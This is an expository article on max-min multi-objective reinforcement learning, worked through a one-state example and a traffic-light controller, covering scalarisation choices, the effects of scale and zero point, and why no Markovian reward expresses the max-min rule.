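# Max-min multi-objective reinforcement learning: how the worst-off objective decides, and why the best policy can be left undetermined

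## What does the max-min rule ask of an agent with several reward signals?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In the standard problem, the reward is a single number. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives several numbers, one for each thing the designer cares about. It usually cannot raise all of them together, so it needs a rule for trading one against another. Under the max-min rule, the best policy is the one whose worst result across all the objectives is as high as possible.

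Many problems have several objectives. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, whose operators want to generate power, irrigate farmland and avoid floods. Engineers commonly combine such objectives into one reward by hand. They set a large penalty for floods, a bonus for power output and a penalty for unmet irrigation demand, then train the agent and adjust the numbers until its behaviour looks acceptable. Hayes and colleagues call this a semi-blind process. Doubling the reward for power need not double the power generated, and the engineer makes a trade-off that someone else, such as a government, should make. A single reward also hides the reasons for a choice. If a household robot smashes a vase, its designers may learn only that swerving to avoid it would have lowered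 the expected reward by 3.451. With separate objectives, they could have seen that swerving would have made a collision with the family dog 0.5% more likely.

### A traffic light with four rewards

In *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to control the traffic lights at a simulated junction of four roads, with four times as much traffic arriving from the north and south as from the east and west.

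The *state* is what the agent observes at a given moment. At this junction it is a list of 37 numbers, which record the current light phase, how many vehicles stand in each incoming lane and how many of those are barely moving. An *action* is what the agent can do in that state. Here it chooses one of four light phases, such as green for north–south traffic going straight or turning right. The agent chooses again every 30 seconds, and an episode lasts for 300 choices, or two and a half hours of simulated time. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A problem with this structure is called a Markov decision process.

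After each choice, the agent receives four numbers, one per road, each proportional to the negative of the total waiting time on that road. This list is a *vector-valued reward*, and each entry belongs to one *objective*. K is the number of objectives, which is 4 at the junction.

A *policy*, written π, is the agent's way of choosing actions. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, calls a policy stationary if the choice depends only on the current state, and history-dependent if it may also depend on everything that happened before. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same situation, while a randomised policy draws the action from a probability distribution.

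Rewards arrive over many steps, so the agent needs a way to add them up. The *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, shrinks later rewards: a reward t steps ahead counts γ multiplied by itself t times. A steady reward of 1 per step then adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99, the value that Park and colleagues used at the junction. Write rₖ(t) for the reward on objective k at step t. The expected return of policy π on that objective is

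Jₖ(π) = E[ rₖ(0) + γ·rₖ(1) + γ²·rₖ(2) + … ]

where E stands for the average over all the chance events involved: the starting state, the traffic, and any randomness in the policy itself. Listing these returns for all K objectives gives the *return vector*, J(π). At the junction every entry is negative, and the lowest one belongs to the road with the most waiting.

### One state and three actions

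Nobody can work out the junction by hand, but a much smaller case shows the same difficulty. Park and colleagues take it from *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013), which adapted it from a 1982 example by White. The case has only one state, so nothing the agent does changes what it can do next. The agent has two objectives and three actions. Action a₁ gives a reward of (3, 0), which means 3 on the first objective and 0 on the second. Action a₂ gives (0, 3), and action a₃ gives (1, 1).

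With γ = 0.9, a constant reward gives a return of ten times its per-step value. Always playing a₁ yields the return vector (30, 0), always playing a₂ yields (0, 30), and always playing a₃ yields (10, 10). Choosing between a₁ and a₂ by a fair coin toss at every step yields (1.5, 1.5) per step on average, so the expected return is (15, 15).

| Policy | Return vector | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|
| Always a₁ | (30, 0) | 0 |
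| Always a₂ | (0, 30) | 0 |
| Always a₃ | (10, 10) | 10 |
| a₁ and a₂ in turn, starting with a₁ | (15.8, 14.2) | 14.2 |
| a₁ or a₂ by a fair coin at each step | (15, 15) | 15 |

Among the three fixed actions, a₃ has the highest minimum return, 10. The coin policy raises the minimum to 15 without using a₃. No policy can do better, because the two rewards add up to at most 3 at any step, so the two returns add up to at most 30 and the smaller one cannot exceed 15. A biased coin that picks a₁ with probability p produces returns of (30p, 30(1 − p)), one of which is below 15 whenever p ≠ 1/2.

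In ordinary reinforcement learning with a single reward, some stationary deterministic policy is always optimal, as Roijers and colleagues note, so the agent never needs to randomize. Here, randomizing raises the worse-served objective's return by 5 units. Alternating between a₁ and a₂ recovers most of that gain without randomness, but the agent has to remember its last action.

Designers may have reasons to reject randomised policies. Roijers and colleagues observe that tossing a coin to choose a patient's treatment may be inappropriate, and Grand-Clément asks how anyone would explain such a policy to practitioners. If the designer rules out both randomness and memory, the answer in the example changes to a₃, with a minimum of 10. The max-min result therefore depends on which policies the agent may use, and the usual theory allows randomised ones.

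### What the agent can achieve

Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) note in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that return vectors give only a partial ordering. Some policies can't be ranked against each other, because one is better on the first objective and worse on the second. A return vector is *Pareto-dominated* if another achievable one is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. The coin's (15, 15) dominates the (10, 10) of a₃, so someone who cares only about these two objectives has no reason to prefer a₃. Neither (30, 0) nor (15, 15) dominates the other.

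The *achievable region* is the set of all return vectors that some policy can produce. In the example it is a triangle with corners at (30, 0), (0, 30) and (10, 10). The agent can reach points between the corners by randomising. If it picks one of two policies by a coin toss at the start and then sticks with it, its return vector is a weighted average of the two policies' return vectors. The region is therefore convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

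Grand-Clément proves that the same is true of every problem with finitely many states and actions, provided that all objectives share the same transition probabilities. Rewards for different roads at one junction meet this condition, because the cars move in the same way whichever road's waiting time is measured. Under this condition, the region is a polytope, a flat-sided shape with finitely many corners, and each corner comes from a stationary deterministic policy. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) prove a matching result in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, assuming that the process may start in any state.

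Grand-Clément's theorem also implies that stationary policies can reach every point of the region, including those between corners, if they may randomise. An agent can therefore ignore the past and still achieve the best minimum. This can fail when the objectives have different transition probabilities, and Grand-Clément gives a small example in which history-dependent policies reach points that stationary ones cannot.

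In the triangle, the undominated vectors lie on the edge from (30, 0) to (0, 30). Along that edge, any gain for one objective is a loss for the other, so choosing a point requires a further principle.

### The weighted sum and the minimum

A *scalarisation* is a function that turns the return vector into one number, so that policies can compete on a single scale. The most popular choice is a weighted sum. The designer picks a *weight vector* w, a list of non-negative numbers that add up to one, and looks for the policy that solves

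max over π of [ w₁·J₁(π) + w₂·J₂(π) + … + w_K·J_K(π) ].

The max-min problem replaces the weighted sum by the smallest entry:

max over π of [ min over k of Jₖ(π) ].

The number that solves it is the *max-min value*, and any policy whose lowest return equals that number is *max-min optimal*.

The weighted-sum and max-min rules can rank policies very differently. If the first objective in the example has a weight of 0.6 and the second 0.4, always playing a₁ scores 18, the fair coin 15 and a₃ 10, so the weighted sum favours a policy that leaves the second objective with nothing. Under the max-min rule, these policies score 0, 15 and 10. Park and colleagues' main objection to weighted sums is that the designer has no direct control over the individual returns, and weights that look sensible can still leave one objective with a poor return. How poor depends on the shape of the achievable region,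 which the designer does not know beforehand.

Something similar can happen at a junction. Suppose, with invented figures, that one policy gives the north road a return of −40 and the other three roads −10 each, while a second policy gives every road −20. The first policy wins with equal weights, because it averages −17.5 against −20. The second wins under the max-min rule, because its lowest return is −20 rather than −40. Choosing the second policy makes drivers on three roads wait longer so that drivers on the north road wait less. Siddique and colleagues argue that a weighted sum may sharply reduce what some users get for the sake of overall efficiency, and that maximising the minimum often yields solutions that are inefficient overall because it optimises only the lowest return.

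The max-min formula averages over runs first and then takes the minimum. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, explain when that order is reasonable. A company that processes large numbers of videos every day can judge its policy by average results, but a patient who undergoes a treatment once cares how that one course turns out. For the patient, it makes more sense to score each run separately and then average the scores. When the score is the minimum across objectives, this average is called the *expected minimum*.

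The gap between the two quantities can be as large as the scale allows. Suppose the agent in the example tosses its coin only once, at the start, and then always plays a₁ or always plays a₂. Its return vector is still (15, 15), so no policy does better under the max-min rule. But in every run one of the two objectives receives nothing, so the expected minimum is 0.

The max-min rule also depends on the units of measurement, because taking a minimum compares the objectives with each other, which makes sense only if they share a scale. In a weighted sum, as Li and colleagues point out, an objective with very large rewards can dominate the total even at a small weight. Under the max-min rule a larger scale has the opposite effect. If all rewards on the first objective in the example are doubled, the best policy moves from the fair coin to one that plays a₁ a third of the time. Its return vector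 is (10, 20) in the old units and (20, 20) after the doubling. The first objective looks better off than before, so it receives less in the old units. Park and colleagues use this effect deliberately to let a designer favour one objective over another. At the junction the problem is mild, because all four rewards measure waiting time. Waiting time and fuel consumption have no common unit, so if an agent must weigh one against the other, somebody has to decide how many seconds count as much as a litre.

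### Where the rule comes from

The max-min rule is much older than its use in reinforcement learning. In social choice theory, the study of how a group should choose among alternatives, it is called the egalitarian rule, and it selects the alternative that makes the lowest individual utility as high as possible. Economists also call it Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who held that social arrangements should be judged by how the worst-off fare under them, a position that remains in dispute. Theorists often extend the rule to leximin, which breaks ties by comparing the second-lowest utilities, then the third-lowest, and so on. Engineers use the same rule for practical reasons, and Park and colleagues give two examples. In wireless networks, an operator who has promised all customers the same data rate wants to raise the rate of the worst-served one. In cloud computing, a job often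 cannot move to its next stage until the slowest of several tasks has finished, so only the longest delay matters.

### A number and a policy

The max-min problem has two answers, a number called the max-min value and a policy that attains it. At a traffic junction, the value is the best service that the worst-served road can get. An engineer needs the policy to decide when to turn each light green.

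In the one-state example the max-min value is 15, because the two returns add up to at most 30 and the fair coin splits that total evenly. This value does not determine the policy, because an agent that tosses its coin at every step and an agent that tosses it once at the start both attain 15, although they behave quite differently after the first toss. A method can also find the right value and still produce the wrong policy. Park and colleagues use the same example to show a calculation that correctly gives 15, while the deterministic policies that go with it leave one of the two objectives with a return of 0.

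## Why does the worst-off objective decide the choice?

The minimum of a list rises only when its smallest entry rises. Suppose an agent has the return vector (10, 14), and the second return increases to 25 while the first stays the same. A sum with weights of 1/2 rises from 12 to 17.5, but the minimum is still 10. Increasing the first return would raise the minimum until the first return equals the second. After that, both returns must rise to increase the minimum.

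### An opponent who picks the weights

The minimum can also be written as a weighted sum. A weighted average of some numbers is never lower than the smallest of them, and it equals the smallest when all the weight sits there. So for any policy π,

min over k of Jₖ(π) = min over w of [ w₁·J₁(π) + … + w_K·J_K(π) ].

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion* (Byeon, Park and colleagues, 2025) turns this identity into a game between two players. The learner picks the policy, the adversary picks the weights, and whatever one gains the other loses. The adversary is imaginary, but a max-min agent behaves as if someone saw its policy and then chose the weights that give it the lowest score.

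In the one-state example, with a discount factor of 0.9, always playing a₁ earns (30, 0). Adversary then chooses the weights (0, 1), which makes the score 0. The fair coin earns (15, 15), and Adversary can't lower its score because every weight vector gives 15. Always playing a₁ scored higher than the coin when the designer fixed the weights at 0.6 and 0.4 in advance, because Adversary couldn't change them afterwards.

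Adversary gains nothing by moving second. If it had to announce its weights first, it could announce one half for each objective, and no policy could then earn more than 15, which is half of the highest possible total. Byeon and colleagues show that the two orders of play give the same value in general. The standard minimax theorem does not apply directly, because a return is not a concave function of the policy's action probabilities, so they rely on a result that Park and colleagues derived from the dual of a linear program.

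### Weights that follow the lowest return

In a learning algorithm, an update rule plays the part of Adversary. Park, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, adjust the weights by gradient descent, taking small steps in the direction that lowers the weighted value fastest. The slope of that value with respect to one objective's weight is the current policy's return on that objective. So each step lowers every weight in proportion to the return on its objective, and the algorithm then moves the weights back to the nearest list of non-negative numbers that sum to one.

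With weights of (0.5, 0.5), returns of (20, 10) and a step size of 0.01, the step lowers the weights to (0.3, 0.4). Adding 0.15 to each corrects the total back to 1, giving (0.45, 0.55). The objective with the lower return gains weight overall, even though its return is positive and its weight fell at first, because the final change depends on how its return compares with the others. At the traffic junction, all returns are negative, so every weight rises before the correction. The weight for the road with the most waiting rises most, which is how the agent came to put more weight on the busy north and south roads.

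*Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar update to train one language model on several kinds of reasoning problem. A task gains weight whenever its reward is below the current weighted average of all the tasks. The model was trained on number puzzles called Countdown, logic puzzles called Zebra and a pattern-finding task called ARC. In its strict form, the update put nearly all the weight on whichever task was worst at the time, as the formula implies, and kept it there until another task became worse. Countdown got almost no weight after the first steps.

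Training only on the worst-off task is a poor method, even for someone who cares only about the minimum. Tasks often share structure, so practice on one can help another. Corrado, Huang and Hanna (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling*, add that an agent that rarely practises a task has only a noisy estimate of how well it does there, so the algorithm may be slow to detect that this task has become the worst. Corrado and colleagues use the weights as probabilities of practising each task, and keep every probability above a small floor. Byeon and colleagues give Adversary a bonus for spreading its weights. Ramesh and colleagues also track how fast each task is improving, so that a weak task that is already catching up gets less extra weight. The bonus and the improvement signal both make training smoother, but with either one the algorithm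 no longer optimises the minimum alone.

### When the returns come out equal

Max-min solutions often have equal returns, because an opponent who always picks the lowest return penalises any policy that neglects an objective. Engineers call this the equaliser rule. It holds if the Pareto frontier, the set of undominated return vectors, contains a point where all K returns are equal. The max-min solution is then at that point.

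Let c be the return on every objective at the equal point, which no policy dominates. A policy with a minimum return above c would dominate that point, so none exists. A policy with a minimum of exactly c and some other return above c would also dominate it, so that is impossible too. Every max-min policy therefore has a return of c on every objective.

Park and colleagues credit the rule to *Weighted Max-Min Resource Allocation for Frequency Selective Channels* (Zehavi, Leshem and colleagues, 2010), which considers how to divide time on a set of radio frequencies among several users. If one user's data rate is above the lowest, the operator can take a little of that user's time on some frequency and share it among the others. This raises all the other rates, and therefore the minimum, so the original division was not the best one. The argument relies on airtime being useful to every user,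 so it fails where a gain on one objective cannot be converted into a gain on another.

A maze that Park and colleagues used as a test shows this. Its four rooms contain one item of the first type and three of the second, and collecting an item gives a reward of 1 on the objective for its type. An agent with enough time can collect everything, which gives returns of (1, 3) if we ignore discounting. This vector dominates every other achievable one, so it is the whole Pareto frontier. The agent can make the two returns equal by leaving behind two items of the second type, which gives (1, 1), but that point is not on the frontier.

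The max-min value in the maze is 1, and both (1, 3) and (1, 1) attain it, so collecting a second and third item of the second type does not raise the score. The adversary's best weights are (1, 0), because any weight on the second objective would help an agent that can collect three items of that type. For problems with two returns, *Resource Allocation for Wireless Fading Relay Channels* (2007) treats the equaliser rule as one case among several, which applies when the best weight is strictly between 0 and 1. The maze falls outside that case because the best weight on the first objective is 1.

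### Changing the units and the zero

Whether two returns are equal depends on how the designer scaled each reward, so equal returns are not necessarily fair. In the one-state example, doubling the first reward cut the best share of a₁ from a half to a third. If the designer instead multiplies the original first reward by 10 and changes nothing else, an agent that plays a₁ with probability p earns 30p per step on the first objective and 3(1 − p) on the second. The two are equal when p = 1/11, so the best policy plays a₁ once in eleven steps on average and a₂ the rest of the time. In the original units, the return vector moves from (15, 15) to about (2.7, 27.3).

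The zero point also matters, which is more surprising to anyone used to ordinary reinforcement learning. Adding 3 to the first reward at every step, whatever the agent does, changes the actions' rewards to (6, 0), (3, 3) and (4, 1). Always playing a₂ now gives a minimum of 3 per step. Mixing in a₁ with probability p lowers the second reward to 3 − 3p, and a₃ has a minimum of only 1. Always playing a₂ is therefore best, even though it gives the first objective a reward of 0 in the original units. Smaller shifts have smaller effects. Adding 1 instead of 3 makes it best to play a₁ a third of the time.

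With a single reward, such a shift would not change the ranking of policies, because it adds the same constant, 3/(1 − γ), which is 30 here, to every policy's return. A weighted sum also keeps its ranking, for the same reason. (If the agent can end the task early, a shift may matter even with one reward, because it changes how much the agent gains by continuing.) The max-min ranking is sure to stay the same only if the designer adds the same amount to every objective or multiplies them all by the same positive number.

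A designer can easily shift a reward's zero point by accident. For example, a traffic engineer might count only the waiting beyond each road's usual delay. This adds a different constant to each road's reward, so the lights may serve a different road first.

### Dividing by a target

Since the scale matters anyway, a designer can set it on purpose. *Weighted max-min* divides each return by a positive target Tₖ and maximises the lowest ratio:

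max over π of [ min over k of Jₖ(π)/Tₖ ].

With targets of 20 and 10 in the one-state example, the best policy plays a₁ two thirds of the time and earns (20, 10), so both ratios are 1. With targets of 20 and 20, the best policy earns (15, 15), so both ratios are 0.75. Zehavi and colleagues use this kind of ratio to test whether an operator can promise a list of desired data rates. The list is feasible if and only if the highest achievable minimum ratio is at least 1.

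The designer sets these targets beforehand and they stay fixed, unlike the weights that Adversary picks. Zehavi and colleagues multiply the rates by factors, which is the same as dividing them by targets. In one of their examples, the first user has a factor of 1 and the second a factor of 1.25. The first user ends up with a rate of 45 and the second with 36, so their scaled rates are equal, because 36 times 1.25 is 45. As with the doubled reward, the user with the larger factor gets the lower rate.

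A designer can map the frontier by trying many sets of targets. On a plot with two objectives, each pair of targets defines a straight line from the origin. If that line crosses the frontier, the solution is the crossing point. Park and colleagues propose to solve the problem for a range of such lines and fill in the points between them. This method can find every frontier point whose returns are all positive, since each is the only solution when its own returns serve as the targets. It cannot find the corner (30, 0), which would need a target of zero, but a target close to zero gives a solution close to the corner. In the maze, most lines do not cross the frontier, and the solutions then include wasteful vectors such as (1, 1) alongside (1, 3).

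### Measuring from the best instead of from zero

Weighted max-min deals with scale and leaves the zero point where it was. *Tchebycheff scalarisation* is an older method that moves the zero. It starts from the highest return that any policy could earn on each objective alone, written Jₖ*, and looks at how far the policy falls short of it. The best policy is the one that solves

min over π of [ max over k of λₖ·(Jₖ* − Jₖ(π)) ],

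where the λₖ are preferences that the designer chooses. Adding 3 to a reward at every step raises Jₖ* and Jₖ(π) by the same amount, so the shift cancels. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, brought this rule into reinforcement learning with a guarantee about what it reaches. (Their version adds a tiny constant to each shortfall.) By varying the preferences over positive numbers, a designer can reach every policy that no other policy beats on all objectives at once, and no others. That set includes policies like the one that earns (1, 1) in the maze. When the solution is unique, though, it is also Pareto optimal.

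Qiu and colleagues prefer this rule to weighted sums because it gives the designer finer control. In the one-state example, a weighted sum with equal weights scores all points on the edge from (30, 0) to (0, 30) equally, and any other weights select one of the two corners. Tchebycheff preferences of 0.6 and 0.4 select (18, 12), and other preferences select other points. If the agent may only use the three fixed actions, no weighted sum selects a₃, because one of the corners always scores at least 15 and a₃ scores 10. Equal Tchebycheff preferences do select it, because a₃ falls short by 20 on each objective while the other two actions each fall short by 30 on one.

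Scale still matters, but it now has the opposite effect. Multiplying the first reward by 10 makes its shortfall ten times as large, so the best policy favors that objective more, raising the share of a₁ to 10/11.

To remove this effect as well, Corrado and colleagues subtract the agent's return on each task from a reference return, then divide this shortfall by the gap between the reference and what a policy that acts at random would earn. The table gives the best probability of playing a₁ under each measure, with the highest possible return as the reference.

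| Change to the first reward | Maximise the lowest return | Minimise the largest shortfall | Minimise the largest normalised shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Multiplied by 10 | 1/11 | 10/11 | 1/2 |
| 3 added at every step | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The result in the last column still depends on a choice, because someone has to set the references. Lowering the reference on the second objective from 30 to 20 moves the best return vector from (15, 15) to about (15.7, 14.3). Corrado and colleagues say that when tasks conflict, users may set lower references for the ones that matter less to them.

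The same thing can happen by mistake. The best possible return is rarely known in advance, so Corrado and colleagues estimate it as the best return seen so far. If an agent is stuck at a low return on a task, this reference is also low, so the agent seems close to its goal and gets too little practice on a task where it could still improve. In their robot experiments, they start the reference at the highest conceivable return, 5,000, and switch to the best observed return only when the agent succeeds more than half the time. This works for tasks where success is defined.

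Any normalisation must therefore be justified. Dividing by a target treats two objectives as equally well served when they reach the same fraction of the targets set for them. Dividing by a range treats them as equally well served when they have covered the same fraction of the distance from random behaviour to the best. Both views are reasonable, and the mathematics gives no grounds for preferring one.

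Sometimes the designer can avoid comparing different kinds of objectives. Park and colleagues (2026) apply the max-min rule only to "homogeneous objectives", such as the waiting times on different roads, and put a limit on other quantities, such as greenhouse-gas emissions. Similarly, for a network that carries both calls and data, Zehavi and colleagues give each caller a fixed minimum rate and divide what is left among the data users by max-min. Someone still has to set the emissions limit, but doesn't have to convert emissions into waiting time.

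### An objective that nothing can improve

If we add a third objective to the one-state example, with a reward of 0.5 at every step whatever the agent does, its return is always 5. The max-min value falls from 15 to 5, and every policy that keeps the other two returns at 5 or more is now optimal. These policies include the fair coin, playing a₁ five times out of six, and always playing a₃, even though the coin gives the first two objectives higher returns than always playing a₃ does and leaves the third unchanged. If the third objective's reward is 0 instead of 0.5, every policy is optimal, including those that give another objective a return of 0. A third objective with a fixed return of 20 would not affect the choice, since it would never be the lowest.

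During learning, the weights drift towards the objective that the agent cannot affect. Once that objective has all the weight, the weighted reward is the same whatever the agent does, so training on the other objectives stops. The improvement signal that Ramesh and colleagues use would not help, because their formula also gives a task more weight if it never improves.

One response is to drop objectives the agent cannot learn. Corrado and colleagues tested an earlier method that labels a task "unsolvable" if its return has not passed a hand-set threshold after a fixed number of steps. The agent then stops practising that task until a later stage of training. But a task that is slow to learn can look unsolvable for a long time. In one experiment, an agent had to learn to control six simulated bodies, including a four-legged robot called Ant. Under all the rival methods, Ant got about 30% of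 the practice for most of the training and the agent made no progress on it, so someone who saw only those runs might have judged it unsolvable. Under Corrado and colleagues' own method, Ant got 40–70% of the practice for the first 50 million steps, and the agent solved it.

Measuring each objective by its shortfall from the best achievable value handles the problem more neatly, at least in theory. If no policy can improve an objective, its shortfall is zero under every policy, so it does not affect the choice. Researchers in supervised learning, where a program learns to predict from labelled examples, use the same idea to deal with noise. Some groups of data contain errors that no predictor can avoid, and *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) points out that the usual worst-group method does not subtract them. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine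 Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) constructs a case with one clean source of data and one that has an unavoidable error of 0.25. The predictor with the lowest worst-case error falls short of the best predictor for a source by up to 0.21. Choosing the predictor with the smallest worst-case shortfall reduces this to 0.03. The improvement is only in the worst case, and there are always sources on which the first predictor does better.

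The subtraction requires knowing the best achievable return, which is uncertain when a task might be impossible or just slow to improve. The normalised version also fails when no policy can do better than random behaviour on an objective, because the best return then equals the random return and the formula divides by zero.

How the controller scores the worst-off road also raises a moral question. Suppose roadworks block the junction's north road, so that its drivers wait just as long whatever the lights do. If the controller maximises the lowest return, the north road's return alone can determine the score, and serving the other roads well does little to raise it. If the controller instead minimises the largest shortfall from the best return each road could get, it serves the other three roads properly, but it treats the north road's drivers as having no complaint even though they wait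 longest.

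## Why can an ordinary reward function not express the max-min rule?

If a single reward function ranked policies exactly as the max-min rule does, a designer with K rewards could use any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For each policy, the adversary picks weights that make the weighted sum of the returns equal to the minimum. These weights differ between policies, so they don't define a single reward function, which has to stay the same whichever policy the agent follows.

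In the one-state example, where the actions earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), no single reward function can rank policies as the max-min rule does. Suppose one did, and that it gives r₁ for action a₁ and r₂ for action a₂. Always playing a₁ and always playing a₂ both have a lowest return of 0, so they tie under the max-min rule, and r₁ must equal r₂. An agent that tosses a fair coin between the two actions then also earns r₁ per step, so it ties with the other two policies under this reward. But its lowest return is 15, so the max-min rule ranks it above both.

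### The theorem and its proof

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a general version of this argument. A reward is *Markovian* if it depends only on the current state and action. Skalse and Abate consider any rule that ranks policies by their K expected returns, and ask when a single Markovian reward can produce the same ranking of all policies without changing the states, actions, transition probabilities or discount factor. Their Theorem 1 shows that if such a reward exists, some fixed weighted sum of the K original rewards, possibly with negative weights, also produces that ranking. So if no fixed weighted sum can reproduce a rule's ranking, no Markovian reward can.

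The proof uses the *occupancy measure* d(s,a), the discounted expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. With γ = 0.9, the fair coin in the example has an occupancy of 5 for a₁, 5 for a₂ and 0 for a₃. The expected return under any Markovian reward r is the reward for each state and action times its occupancy, added up:

J(π) = Σ d(s,a)·r(s,a).

The K original returns and the return under the proposed single reward are therefore all linear functions of the policy's occupancy measure. Two policies with the same return vector tie under the rule, so they must also have the same return under the single reward. The occupancy measures of all policies fill a region with room to move a little way in every direction the problem allows, so by linearity this relationship also holds beyond the region. The single return must then be a weighted sum of the K returns, possibly plus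 a constant, because any linear function that stays constant whenever K other linear functions do has this form.

The lowest return usually fails this test. Along a straight line between two occupancy measures, a weighted sum changes at a constant rate, but the lowest return can rise and then fall, as it does between the policy that always chooses a₁ and the one that always chooses a₂. Skalse and Abate conclude in Corollary 3 that no Markovian reward expresses the max-min rule unless one objective has the lowest return under every policy. In that case, the reward for that objective is enough, because the others never matter.

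The corollary should allow a further exception, for objectives that rank policies the same way. Take two actions that earn (0, 1) and (3, 2). An agent that plays the second action with probability p earns 3p per step on the first objective and 1 + p on the second. The first is lower when p is below a half and the second is lower when p is above it, so neither is always the lowest. But both rise with p, and so does their minimum, so the first reward alone ranks all policies as the max-min rule does. The omission does little harm in practice, because there is no trade-off to make between such objectives.

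### Harsanyi's theorem about groups

Skalse and Abate compare their result to the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about how a group should combine its members' preferences. Suppose that each member assigns a utility to every outcome and judges a lottery by its expected utility, and that the group does the same with its own utility. Suppose also that whenever two lotteries give every member the same expected utility, they give the group the same expected utility. Then the group's utility must be a linear combination of the members' utilities. In reinforcement learning, the objectives correspond to the members and the possible runs to the outcomes.

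Harsanyi assumed finitely many outcomes and considered every lottery over them. An agent may face infinitely many possible runs, and it can produce only those lotteries that result from some policy. Harsanyi's conclusion does not hold in general under those conditions, so Skalse and Abate needed a separate proof.

The max-min rule meets the condition about ties, because two policies that give every objective the same expected return also have the same minimum. It differs from a weighted sum because it breaks the assumption that the group ranks lotteries by the expected value of a fixed score. Under that assumption, a coin toss between two options scores halfway between them, so it can never be preferred to both. Under the max-min rule, a toss between always choosing a₁ and always choosing a₂ has a value of 15, while each of the two policies has a value of 0.

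### Why rank every policy?

A designer might object that the theorem sets too high a standard, because an agent only needs the best policy, not the order of the others. Skalse and Abate show that this weaker standard is easy to meet if the best policy is stationary and deterministic. A reward of 0 for the action that the policy takes in each state, and −1 for every other action, makes that policy the only optimal one, but the designer has to know the policy before writing the reward. In the one-state example, if the designer forbids randomness and memory, the best max-min policy is to always take a₃, and a reward of 0 for a₃ and −1 for the other two actions makes this the only optimal policy.

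Skalse and Abate use the higher standard mainly because training in a complicated environment rarely finds the best policy. The agent ends up with an imperfect one, and a reward that ranks the best policy first could still rank a nearly perfect policy below a terrible one. For the same reason, *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an agent's task by the rankings they can express.

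If the best policy is randomised, an ordinary reward function cannot meet even the weaker standard. Under a Markovian reward, the optimal policies are exactly those that choose only optimal actions in every state, so if a coin toss between two actions is optimal, each action on its own is optimal too. Skalse and Abate give the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, which no Markovian reward can make the only optimal policy. Likewise, any Markovian reward that makes a fair coin toss between a₁ and a₂ optimal also makes it optimal to always choose a₁, which gives the second objective nothing.

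### Averaging first, or taking the minimum first

The expected minimum scores each run separately, whereas the max-min rule averages over runs before it takes the minimum. Write Gₖ for the discounted total reward on objective k in a single run, so that Jₖ is the average of Gₖ. Then

E[ min over k of Gₖ ] ≤ min over k of E[ Gₖ ].

This follows from Jensen's inequality because the minimum is a concave function. More directly, the lowest return in every run is no higher than the return on the first objective, so the average of the lowest returns is no higher than J₁. The same holds for J₂ and the other objectives.

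Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, call the quantity on the left the expected scalarised return and the one on the right the scalarised expected return. Subramani and colleagues call them inner and outer, according to whether the function is inside or outside the average. Peng and colleagues point out that a policy can have the highest possible scalarised expected return and an expected scalarised return of 0, as the agent that tosses its coin only once does in the one-state example.

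| Policy | Expected returns | Lowest expected return | Expected minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coin toss at the start, then a₁ or a₂ for ever | (15, 15) | 15 | 0 |
| A coin toss between a₁ and a₂ at every step | (15, 15) | 15 | about 12.2 |
| a₁ and a₂ in turn, starting with a₁ | (15.8, 14.2) | 14.2 | 14.2 |

The two measures rank these policies in opposite orders. Alternating ranks last by the lowest expected return, because it takes a₁ first and discounting gives the first step the most weight. It ranks first by the expected minimum, because its returns don't vary by chance. An agent that tosses a coin at every step usually favours one objective by chance, mostly in the early steps, so its lower return averages about 2.8 below 15.

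Each measure captures a different idea of fairness. A high lowest expected return means that every objective has good prospects before the run starts, while a high expected minimum means that every objective tends to do well in the run that actually happens. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and two patients who need it equally. Most people would think it fairer to toss a coin than to pick a favourite. Tossing a coin raises the lowest expected benefit from nothing to half a dose, but the expected minimum is zero either way, because one patient always goes without. If the hospital could split the dose and half a dose did half as much good, splitting it would give the same lowest expected return as tossing the coin, so that measure would give no reason to prefer splitting.

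Average results are a safer guide for an agent that runs many times than for one that runs once. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, study what a designer loses by optimising for infinitely many runs when the agent will have only n. For scores that do not change too abruptly, which include the minimum, they prove that the loss is at most proportional to 1/√n. The one-toss policy shows the effect if the agent tosses a fresh coin at the start of each run. When each objective's returns are averaged over n runs, the expected value of the lower average is 0 for one run, 7.5 for two, about 11.3 for ten and about 13.8 for a hundred.

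### Randomness for one measure, memory for the other

An agent maximising the minimum of expected returns may need to randomise, but it does not need to remember past states or actions. This follows from Grand-Clément's theorem about objectives that share the same transition probabilities. Park and colleagues rely on the same property when they rewrite the max-min problem in terms of occupancy measures.

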